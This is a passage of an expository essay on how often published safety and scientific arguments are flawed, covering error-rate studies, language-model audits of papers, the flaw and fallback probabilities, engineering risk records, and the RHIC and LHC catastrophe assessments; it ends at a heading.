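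Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in science, so they used data from hospitals. Studies of drug charts found errors in 1.2% to 31% of cases, with a median of about 5%, and 15% to 40% of those errors concerned the dose. These figures imply a wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of cases. Hospital staff know that a wrong dose can kill, but they work quickly and under pressure. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess.

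They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found that about 11% of individual statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying errors. Editors and reviewers at prestigious journals therefore let many small errors through, but the 11% figure doesn't measure the chance that a paper's conclusion is false.

### Audits with language models

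Language models can now check thousands of papers for errors, which would take human reviewers years. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. They limited the search to mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. GPT-5 reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the conference or journal, had at least one mistake that it marked as potentially substantive.

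To test their checker, Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the mistakes it had reported and agreed that 263 (83%) were real. They also inserted 90 errors into copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

The reviewers counted a mistake as substantive if it might change some of the results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader. This definition is much broader than that of a flaw that voids an estimate. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the true number was about 0.3 million. The reviewers counted this as substantive because it could mislead people, but the paper's main conclusion might still hold. The range of 24% to 36% is therefore an overestimate of the probability that an argument has a flaw that voids its estimate.

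Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a single counterexample shows that a theorem is false. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from 656 papers and searched for counterexamples. The papers appeared online between January 2025 and July 2026, before any formal review. The study sorted the results by how much they mattered:

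| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the wording, with a clear intended meaning | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Almost two thirds of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false as written, but only about one in 17 had a problem that threatened a central claim. The later papers did better, and Gehrunger thinks some authors had already used AI to find and fix mistakes. He also suggests that more of the later papers were partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. The later figure of 1.5% comes from just two papers, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher or lower. The study could not detect a faulty proof of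 a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples.

Even heavily refereed theorems often contain harmless errors. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal into a language that a computer can check. An AI audit found that in seven papers, the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. One theorem about polynomials, for instance, allowed the number of variables to be zero, a case in which it fails. Browning and colleagues call essentially all these errors trivial, and the intended results still stood. Most of the 50 papers had theorems that were easy to translate, so they may not represent the whole journal.

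The same audit found mistakes in Browning and colleagues' own translations of 11 other papers. Mathematicians looking for exactly this kind of mistake had already reviewed these translations in depth. This result is perhaps more useful for judging a safety report, because it gives a rate of errors remaining after a careful check.

OpenAI's manuscripts show a similar split between fatal and repairable errors. Three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, were withdrawn. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 14 other proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, four days after the release. Mathematicians had had very little time to look for more errors by then.

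### Errors in the audits

An audit's own reasoning may also be flawed. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped to find 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, the computer scientist Durrett (2026) asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to look at a few of them. The first alleged error on the list was a claim that simulations of galaxies agreed with observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 were the AI's mistakes.

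*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three models, given the full texts of articles from eight journals, all reported "clear errors" in most of the articles. The number depended much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that it mostly reflected how readily each model reported an error. Older automated methods can also mislead. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced, but its researchers later re-audited the papers and corrected the record. They warn that a badly designed audit can report a large effect that comes from its method rather than from the literature.

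Audits can also miss the most important flaws. A reviewer can check every line of a risk model and still not notice what it leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The error behind Castle Bravo was also an omission, though in that case the designers had never included the missing reaction.

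### Are published papers a fair comparison?

A safety report for a major experiment may go through several rounds of expert review, while many papers receive a quick look from two or three referees. This is a good reason to assign the report a lower probability of being flawed than an average paper. How much lower depends on how many flaws the extra review would catch that ordinary review would miss.

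Suppose that about 1% of ordinary papers have a flaw serious enough to void their main conclusion. This is the upper end of the modelled retraction range and somewhat below the rate of major errors in Gehrunger's later papers. The extra review would have to catch 90% of these flaws to bring the rate down to one in 1,000, and 99% to bring it down to one in 10,000. All of Litvak's systems together caught less than 99%, though they were tested on planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A reader who gives a safety report a flaw probability of one in 10,000 is therefore assuming a very good review.

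Reviewers sometimes miss a simple error repeatedly. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes a magnet unit for the Large Hadron Collider that exploded during a test in 2007 because of a design defect. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said that his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces". They had missed it in the design and in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. The four reviews therefore did not provide four independent chances of finding the defect, though one case can't establish how often reviews fail, and people remember failures of review more readily than successes.

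Safety reports also have problems that ordinary papers often don't. Many deal with conditions that nobody has observed, so an experiment can't quickly expose a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it, whether they are advocates hoping to show that something is safe or protesters hoping to show that it is dangerous. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a carefully reviewed report's argument is flawed might be between one in 1,000 and a few in 100. No study has measured this rate directly, and particular features of a report could justify an estimate outside that range.

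### Engineering estimates and what happened afterwards

A few technologies have been in use long enough to compare a stated probability of disaster with the record. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from NASA's managers.

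NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about one in 68, which is close to the engineers' figure. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. Their estimate is far more likely to have been wrong, and someone could conclude this from the record without knowing how they had reached it.

Both shuttle losses followed warnings. Before Challenger's launch, Johnson recounts, engineers at a contractor argued that the rubber rings sealing its booster rockets would not work in the cold. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation punctured Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Managers had ignored engineers' concerns and near misses on earlier flights. Investigators blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam.

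Nuclear power has a less dramatic record. The Reactor Safety Study, which American regulators published in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of meltdowns at that rate was about 0.7. But five reactors had suffered severe core damage in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, or about seven times the predicted rate.

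The comparison is rough because the study analysed two American plants, while Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design, and a single tsunami led to the damage to all three reactors at Fukushima. Counting three accidents instead of five reactors gives about four times the predicted rate. An estimate four to seven times too low could matter a great deal to a regulator, but the shuttle managers' estimate was about 1,500 times too low.

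The reactor study probably did better because its analysts could use failure records for pumps, valves and other parts. Its estimate was also fairly moderate. No technology has run long enough to test a claim of one in a billion per year, so the record of engineering models can't show how often estimates that low are correct.

### Johnson's test for courts

A judge who is asked to stop a dangerous experiment may have a safety report but very little basis for choosing f, the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Johnson agrees with Ord and colleagues that the chance that an assessment is mistaken can be far greater than the probability of catastrophe it gives. But he thinks that nobody can put a number on that chance, and that courts should instead examine the people and institutions behind the assessment, looking mainly for conflicts of interest, institutional pressure and reliance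 on untested assumptions.

He developed the approach in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) with four categories, and the 2021 article has five:

- **Defective theory.** A judge should place less confidence in an assessment that rests on a new theory or a fast-changing field. The official grounds for believing that colliders could not create dangerous black holes changed twice between 1999 and 2008.
- **Faulty scientific work.** The court should ask how novel the model is, how many layers of assumption it has, how complex the calculations are and where the data came from.
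- **Credulity and neglect.** Some organisations are too ready to believe good news or ignore warnings, as NASA did. Long arguments that depend on many judgement calls also leave more room for bias than short ones.
- **Lack of independence.** The court should find out whether the assessors work for the organisation that wants to run the experiment, or would benefit personally if it went ahead.
- **Fraud.** Ord and colleagues leave deliberate deception out of their analysis, but Johnson thinks that courts should consider it. He stresses that there is no sign of dishonesty in the collider's safety assessments.

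Johnson doesn't think that a court should stop an experiment merely because scientists have been wrong before. Astronomers once believed that the stars were points on a giant sphere around the Earth, but that mistake doesn't help a judge tell a dangerous experiment from a harmless one. He wants a test under which either the plaintiffs or the scientists could win. He also points out that courts have made decisions without calculated probabilities for hundreds of years, such as whether a driver took reasonable care.

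The test uses evidence that an average error rate leaves out. Two reports might each have 30 steps, but if the laboratory's own staff wrote one and outsiders with nothing to gain wrote the other, a reader has good reason to trust them differently. Independent experts may be hard to find, though. Johnson quotes a claim by CERN, which runs the Large Hadron Collider, that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. Many of the other half know those physicists. A judge who discounted everyone with a connection to the collider might have no experts left.

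The test also leaves judges to estimate how large the risk is. A judge may find that a report has conflicts of interest and untested assumptions, but whether these justify stopping the experiment depends on how likely these problems make a serious flaw and how bad the result could be. Two judges could agree about all five categories and still reach opposite decisions because one thinks the chance of a flaw is 1% and the other thinks it is 20%. If they don't state these numbers, they might never discover why they disagree.

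An analyst can use Johnson's questions to adjust an estimate of the chance of a flaw that is based on error rates. If conflicts of interest were twice as common among flawed reports as among sound ones, finding one would double the odds of a flaw, raising the probability from 1% to about 2%, for example. Nobody has measured how strongly such warning signs predict serious errors, so analysts still have to judge how large the adjustment should be.

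## Estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails

The fallback probability b is harder to estimate than the flaw probability f. Retraction rates and audits give at least a rough idea of how often arguments go wrong, but nobody has recorded how often the disaster happened when a safety argument failed. Ord and colleagues call b the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and say "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider.

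The value of b also often determines the overall estimate. In the table below, only b changes, while the flaw probability stays at 1% and the stated estimate at one in a billion.

| Fallback probability (b) | Corrected estimate | Multiple of the stated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 11 in a billion | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million | about 1,000 |
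| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million |

For a carefully reviewed report, f probably lies between one in 1,000 and a few in 100, a range of perhaps thirtyfold. Sensible people could disagree about b by a much larger factor.

Danger arguments are much less sensitive to b. If the estimated chance of catastrophe is 99% and the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, raising b from one in a million to 10% increases the corrected estimate only from 98.0% to 98.1%.

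### What is left when an argument fails

A failed argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the reader still has all their other evidence and can use it to estimate b. Setting b at one half because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, or at p because the report gives no other number, does not work as a general rule.

Scott Alexander's election example uses a fallback of 50%, which suits a reader who knows nothing about the race. In a footnote to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, he adds that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. A reader who knew the race was for Congress should therefore fall back to about 90%.

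Alexander also explains why b should not equal p. Suppose somebody hallucinates an angel who gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody would adopt that figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. They would keep their earlier estimate, because a worthless source gives no reason to change it.

Sometimes b and p are equal. If Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery, his chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it favours Bob than anyone else, so his chance is the same either way. Alexander mentions one exception, in which the organisers split the jackpot a billion ways and declare everybody a winner. If that counts as winning, and the probability of such a split is above one in a billion, this scenario accounts for most of Bob's chance.

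### Four kinds of failure

Some flawed arguments still reach true conclusions. In mathematics this seems to be the usual outcome, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, the mathematician Ralph Boas, who edited a journal of reviews, thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half of their proofs were wrong. When publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting his mistakes. She could repair all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems.

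The same essay quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors. He suspects that mathematicians' feel for the truth works only in their own field, and he sees nothing like it in risk assessment.

An error can also make a result less extreme than it should be. A bug in the election model might have prevented it from giving the incumbent a chance of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Likewise, a safety report that finds a tiny risk may have overstated it.

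Other errors leave an argument's conclusion unsupported without indicating whether it is true. Suppose the argument that an experiment is safe relies on a certain particle decaying almost instantly, and the calculation of the particle's lifetime turns out to be worthless. The particle might still decay that quickly, or it might last long enough to do harm. The reader then has to rely on other evidence, such as whether nature produces the same particle harmlessly.

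The worst errors leave out something that can itself cause the catastrophe. The designers of Castle Bravo made this mistake when they left out the lithium-7 reaction. If they had noticed the omission before the test, they would have had reason to expect a bigger explosion.

The fallback probability is the average chance of catastrophe across these four kinds of failure, weighted by how likely each is if the argument is flawed:

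b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + w₄b₄

The weights w add up to 1, and each of b₁ to b₄ is the chance of catastrophe after that kind of failure. Here is an example with invented numbers for a report whose stated estimate is one in a billion:

| Effect of the error | Weight | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion still stands | 60% | 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The true risk is even lower | 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ |
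| Only other evidence remains | 27% | 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| There is a new route to catastrophe | 3% | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The contributions add up to a b of about 3 in 10,000. With a flaw probability of 1%, the corrected estimate is about 3 in a million, which is 3,000 times the stated estimate. New routes to catastrophe make up 3% of the failures but account for 99% of b. If their share were 0.3%, with the difference going to failures that leave only other evidence, b would fall to about a ninth. An analyst with limited time should therefore use it to look for things the argument may have left out.

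Analysts also have to treat harmless errors consistently. Suppose that 10% of reports contain an error and that nine in ten of these errors are harmless, leaving a negligible chance of catastrophe. An analyst could count all the errors, setting f at 10% and b at 0.5%, or leave out the harmless ones, setting f at 1% and b at 5%. Either way, fb is 0.05%, but combining the lower f with the lower b would understate the risk tenfold.

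### Assuming the worst

The most cautious choice for a safety argument is b = 1, which treats catastrophe as certain if the argument is flawed. Johnson in effect does this for the Large Hadron Collider. He uses error rates from other scientific work to suggest a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong, and this chance makes up most of his upper bound on the risk.

Engineers who assess critical software have derived the same kind of bound. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who will say only that they are 1−x confident that a system's chance of failing when needed is below y. In the worst case, the chance of failure is y if the expert is right and 1 if wrong. The overall chance is then (1−x)y + x, which is the correction formula with p = y, f = x and b = 1.

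This bound is very demanding. If an engineer is 99% confident in a figure of one in 100,000, the worst-case bound is about one in 100. That is ten times the one in 1,000 that the engineer might have claimed to allow for doubt. Justifying one in 1,000 would require slightly more than 99.9% confidence in the original figure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) warn in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that such conservatism can be "very unforgiving".

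They also describe a case where a less formal allowance for a flawed argument worked well. Experts could not agree that the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, met its target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. Extensive testing later supported the weaker figure.

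Setting b = 1 assumes that the catastrophe is certain if the argument fails. A safety argument with a 1% chance of being flawed then can't bring the estimated risk below 1%, however far-fetched the catastrophe. This worst case is useful as an upper bound but poor for comparing risks. For a danger argument, b = 1 assumes that the catastrophe will happen even if the argument is wrong, so it isn't a cautious way to allow for error.

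Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor assume a worst-case risk below 1 if certainty of failure seems too implausible. If the assessor is 99% confident that the risk is at most one in a billion, and the worst case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is at most about one in 100,000. They want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong and how badly. Data on how badly would help most in estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails.

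### Background rates, second arguments and experts

A background rate is how often a catastrophe happens in comparable cases. Researchers can use the survival record of the genus *Homo* to estimate this rate for extinction from natural causes, but not for catastrophes caused by a new technology.

The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails should be estimated from comparable cases in which the argument also fails. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, imagine an archaeologist testing whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which are equally likely at the start. The test detects a trace element found in British clay, but the makers of 1% of pots added the element themselves, so the test can't tell where those pots came from. If the archaeologist learns that this pot is one of the 1%, the probability that it is British should be the share of those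 pots that are British. That could be 50%, but it could also be 80%, even though British and Italian pots are about equally common overall.

Safety arguments may fail more often for dangerous technologies than for harmless ones, perhaps because the dangerous ones are newer or more complicated. A background rate for all technologies would then underestimate b.

A second argument can sometimes supply a better estimate. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000 per flight. But safety analyses often contain evidence for a weaker "backup claim", for example that the risk is at most one in 10,000 even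 if the main claim is wrong. In this example, that would reduce the passenger's risk to at most about one in 100,000.

The backup claim may be wrong too. If it has a 5% chance of failing when the main claim has failed, and the risk of an accident is one in 100 when both fail, b rises from one in 10,000 to about six in 10,000. The 5% has to assume that the main claim has failed because, if both claims rely on the same assumption, the backup could be much more likely to fail in that case than it usually is.

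Without a suitable rate or second argument, analysts have to ask experts. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three gave very high chances of failure. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their average chance of failure was about one in 100, because the unlikely bad cases raised the average. The risk an expert considers most likely if the argument is flawed can therefore be much lower than b, which must include the bad cases.

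Asking experts what odds they would accept can also mislead. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, says he would hesitate to offer million-to-one odds on almost anything, even that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head, because he could lose so much. His reluctance doesn't mean he gives the monster a one in a million chance of existing there.

### Failed safety arguments and failed danger arguments

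A failed argument for safety or danger does not show that the opposite is true. If the rest of the evidence supports a 2% probability of catastrophe, a reader should adopt that estimate whether the failed argument was for a probability of one in a billion or 95%.

Suppose somebody argues that a dam will collapse because its concrete is cracked, and an inspection finds the concrete sound. Collapse is now less likely because one possible cause has been ruled out, but the ground under the dam may still be unstable. To conclude that the dam is safe, we would also need to know that there is no other serious danger.

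Refuting an argument that humanity will go extinct may also leave a different catastrophe likely. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* gives the example of an asteroid that scientists expect to kill everyone. Although it makes no difference if the asteroid is more destructive than they calculated, finding that it would kill only half of humanity matters a great deal. The chance of extinction might then be low, while the chance of billions of deaths remained high.

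### How much weight a rival model deserves

Doubt about one model does not automatically give weight to another. A model needs evidence and a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen before it deserves any weight. The fact that nobody can rule out a more pessimistic model is not enough to justify giving it even 1% of the weight, an issue that arose in a dispute over nuclear extinction.

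Suppose the standard model of a volcano gives a one in 10,000 chance of a major eruption each year, and a rival model gives 10%. Giving the rival a fixed weight of 1% would raise the estimate to about 11 in 10,000. But if the volcano has been quiet for a century, the chance of that was only about 1 in 38,000 under the rival model, compared with 99% under the standard model. The rival's weight should therefore fall from 1% to less than one in three million, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate.

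The century without observed eruptions is evidence against the rival model because that model predicted eruptions that people would have noticed. We can learn much less from past experience about a model that predicts disaster only from a machine nobody has built. Such a model might deserve substantial weight if its mechanism is plausible, and an optimistic model of the same machine must meet the same standard.

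Fixed minimum weights also break the rules of probability. Karnofsky notes that it is hard to avoid extreme probabilities for everything uncertain without letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to more than 100%. If each of two million such events had at least a one in a million chance, the total would be at least 200%. He also objects when people say they aren't confident enough to assign a probability below one in a million, then conclude that a donation which might save 10⁵⁰ lives has an expected value of 10⁴⁴ lives. This turns confusion about a probability into great confidence in a surprising conclusion. But he also rejects the opposite rule, that a probability should be tiny merely because nobody knows what it is.

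The probability that an argument is flawed is different from a fixed weight given to a rival model. The error rate of similar arguments may be good evidence for a 1% chance that an argument is flawed, but it doesn't follow that a particular pessimistic model is right in that 1% of cases.

### When an extreme result is a warning

A model's output can be evidence against the model. In Gunn and colleagues' example, a test for whether a pot is British gives the wrong answer 30% of the time on ordinary pots and is positive 90% of the time on pots with the added element. The chance that the pot is British is about 95% after five positive results in a row, but only about 62% after 20, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced some negative results by then.

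Unanimous witnesses can create the same problem. Gunn and colleagues consider a case where one police line-up in 10,000 is so biased that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. In that case, ten witnesses who all identify the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do.

An extremely low estimate of the risk of catastrophe can similarly raise the probability that the argument is flawed. Suppose that one in 1,000 sound arguments gives a risk below 10⁻¹⁵, but one in 50 flawed arguments does, because mistakes can produce almost any number. A reader who starts with a 1% probability that the argument is flawed should raise it to about 17% after seeing such a result. These rates are invented, and the size of the increase depends on how much more often flawed arguments produce extreme results.

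Alexander quotes a creationist calculation that puts the chance of a living cell forming by accident at 1 in 10 to the power of 4,478,296. He thinks the arithmetic is probably right. But the calculation assumes that all the parts come together at random, which is only one way life could begin. The chance that this model is wrong is vastly greater than the probability it calculates.

Some extreme probabilities are reasonable. The chance that a well-shuffled pack of cards is in one particular order is about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, because there are that many equally likely orders. Catastrophe estimates rarely come from counting equally likely outcomes, so a figure anywhere near that small is a good reason to recheck the model.

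## The particle accelerator safety assessments

Accelerators drive beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and make them collide, which concentrates a lot of energy in a tiny space. Critics feared that collisions at two accelerators could destroy the Earth. One, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to collide gold nuclei in 1999. The other, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, collides protons, and sometimes lead nuclei, at much higher energies.

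### Three feared outcomes

Physicists think that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could trigger *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Another fear concerned *strange matter*. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down, while strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. Some theorists have suggested that strange matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, a *strangelet*, would attract nuclei if it had a negative charge, and might turn them into more strange matter until the Earth had shrunk to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

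Critics also worried that a collision could create a microscopic black hole, which might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues took strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, most seriously. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, strangelets to last long enough to do harm, those strangelets to have a negative charge, and a collision to produce such a strangelet. They considered each of these conditions unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason why strangelets should be negatively charged or why a collision should produce one.

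### The cosmic ray argument

Natural collisions provide a check that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than any accelerator can supply. If N natural collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much above 1/N. An accelerator that makes n similar collisions then has a risk of roughly n/N at most.

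Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic ray collisions had happened close enough for any resulting vacuum decay to have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. From the ratio of these two numbers, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of vacuum decay at RHIC below 2 in 10³⁶.

The argument can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on how a collision would cause the disaster. But the natural collisions have to resemble the artificial ones. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet at that speed would probably break up, and a black hole without an electric charge might pass straight through the Moon. A collider's beams meet head-on, so their products can be almost at rest and might stay in the Earth.

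### The supernova bound for Brookhaven

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) tried to close this loophole in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* By their estimate, the Moon's survival shows only that the risk from running RHIC for five years is below about one in a thousand, and it gives no useful limit if every strangelet made on the Moon breaks up.

They therefore looked for natural collisions that work like a collider. Now and then, two heavy cosmic rays with nearly equal energies meet almost head-on in space, and anything they create moves slowly enough to survive. If q is the chance that such a collision makes a dangerous strangelet, the argument runs as follows:

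- Slow strangelets collect in the gas between the stars. After ten billion years, the gas that forms a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × q of them.
- A strangelet would turn its star into strange matter and release more energy than a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.
- A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × q of them would explode in this way each year.
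- Such a galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets caused half as many again. This limits q to about 10⁻¹⁹.
- RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its risk is below 2 in a billion per year.

Ord and colleagues apply an error rate of one in 10,000 per step to this argument, which has roughly 30 steps. This gives a flaw probability f of about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the stated annual risk. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds more to the estimated risk than the stated figure does if the fallback probability b, here the annual chance of disaster after such a flaw, is above about one in 1.5 million.

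Some of the 30 steps matter more than others. The limit depends on the cube of the speed below which a strangelet survives a collision. Dar and colleagues assume this speed is a tenth of the speed of light. If the true value were half that, the limit would be eight times weaker. They also consider a more pessimistic case in which strangelets consume stars very slowly, which weakens the limit a hundredfold.

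Other mistakes could remove the limit altogether. Kent (2000), acting as devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for such mistakes. A strangelet might last long enough to start destroying the Earth but decay before it could reach a forming star. It might become harmless on contact with hydrogen, the main gas in space, but grow on contact with heavier nuclei on Earth. The Moon's survival might also be irrelevant if gold nuclei make strangelets much more easily than iron nuclei do, because gold nuclei rarely collide there.

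Jaffe and colleagues accept that these limits can fail under special assumptions, but reply that those assumptions don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. This is a good point about b, because the theoretical reasons for doubting that RHIC can make dangerous strangelets remain even if the supernova argument fails. But those reasons have to be strong, because a limit that might not apply can't make up for a weak theory.

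### How safe is 2 in a billion?

Even if the derivation is sound, the limit it gives may not be low enough. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003, journal publication 2004) converts the limits into expected deaths. A risk of 2 in a billion per year is 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven review, one in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths.

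Kent doubts that the American government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects this calculation still needs another way to account for the difference between killing one person and killing everyone.

The figures, including the 120 deaths, are upper limits rather than predictions, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. They show that the supernova argument alone does not rule out a risk that many people would refuse to accept.

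Kent also found that physicists had misread their own results. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But their limit allows an annual risk as high as 2 in a billion, which would add up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

The first version of the Brookhaven review described even a limit of one in 10,000 on the risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that this reassurance came from the Moon's tiny chance of surviving if disaster at RHIC were nearly certain. In that case, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival would be little evidence against a risk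 of that size.

After Kent's criticisms, the Brookhaven physicists removed these reassurances and said they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation based on the revised review.

Kent also made a mistake. In 2015 he corrected a figure that had doubled one of Brookhaven's limits, after a query from Johnson, who proposed the test for courts. The error had been in print for more than ten years and did not affect the conclusion.

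### What survivors can infer

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, found the gap that had gone unnoticed for RHIC's first five years. We can't infer from the Earth's long survival that natural disasters of this kind are rare, because even if they were common, anybody able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had escaped so far.

This gap matters most for vacuum decay. People on Earth could have survived to notice if cosmic rays had turned Mars into a black hole, or if a distant star had exploded. The survival of other planets and very old stars is therefore useful evidence against black holes and strangelets. But a bubble of new vacuum travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. The limit of 2 in 10³⁶ had relied on the fact that no bubble had reached us.

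Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age to estimate the risk. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated with 99.9% confidence that the average time before such a disaster is more than 1.1 billion years, which puts the natural risk below about one in a billion per year. The Brookhaven review suggests that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 10⁻¹² per year for accelerators.

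The repair also had problems. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent points out that the Earth's formation date is not evidence about disasters that strike only existing planets. If such disasters happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first four billion years as one that formed early. The argument works only for disasters that would also have prevented the Earth from forming, such as vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for finding loopholes in the first version, and they rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay.

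Kent also objects to the factor of 1,000, which is only about ten on the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions. Using ten would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Ord and colleagues add that the repaired figure depends on a complicated model of how fast planets formed.

The published limits for RHIC contained several mistakes, some of which experts missed for years, but none of the corrections revealed a real danger. This history supports a fairly high f for any single limit of this kind. It also offers some support for a low b, though one accelerator is a very small sample.

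### Changing grounds for the Large Hadron Collider

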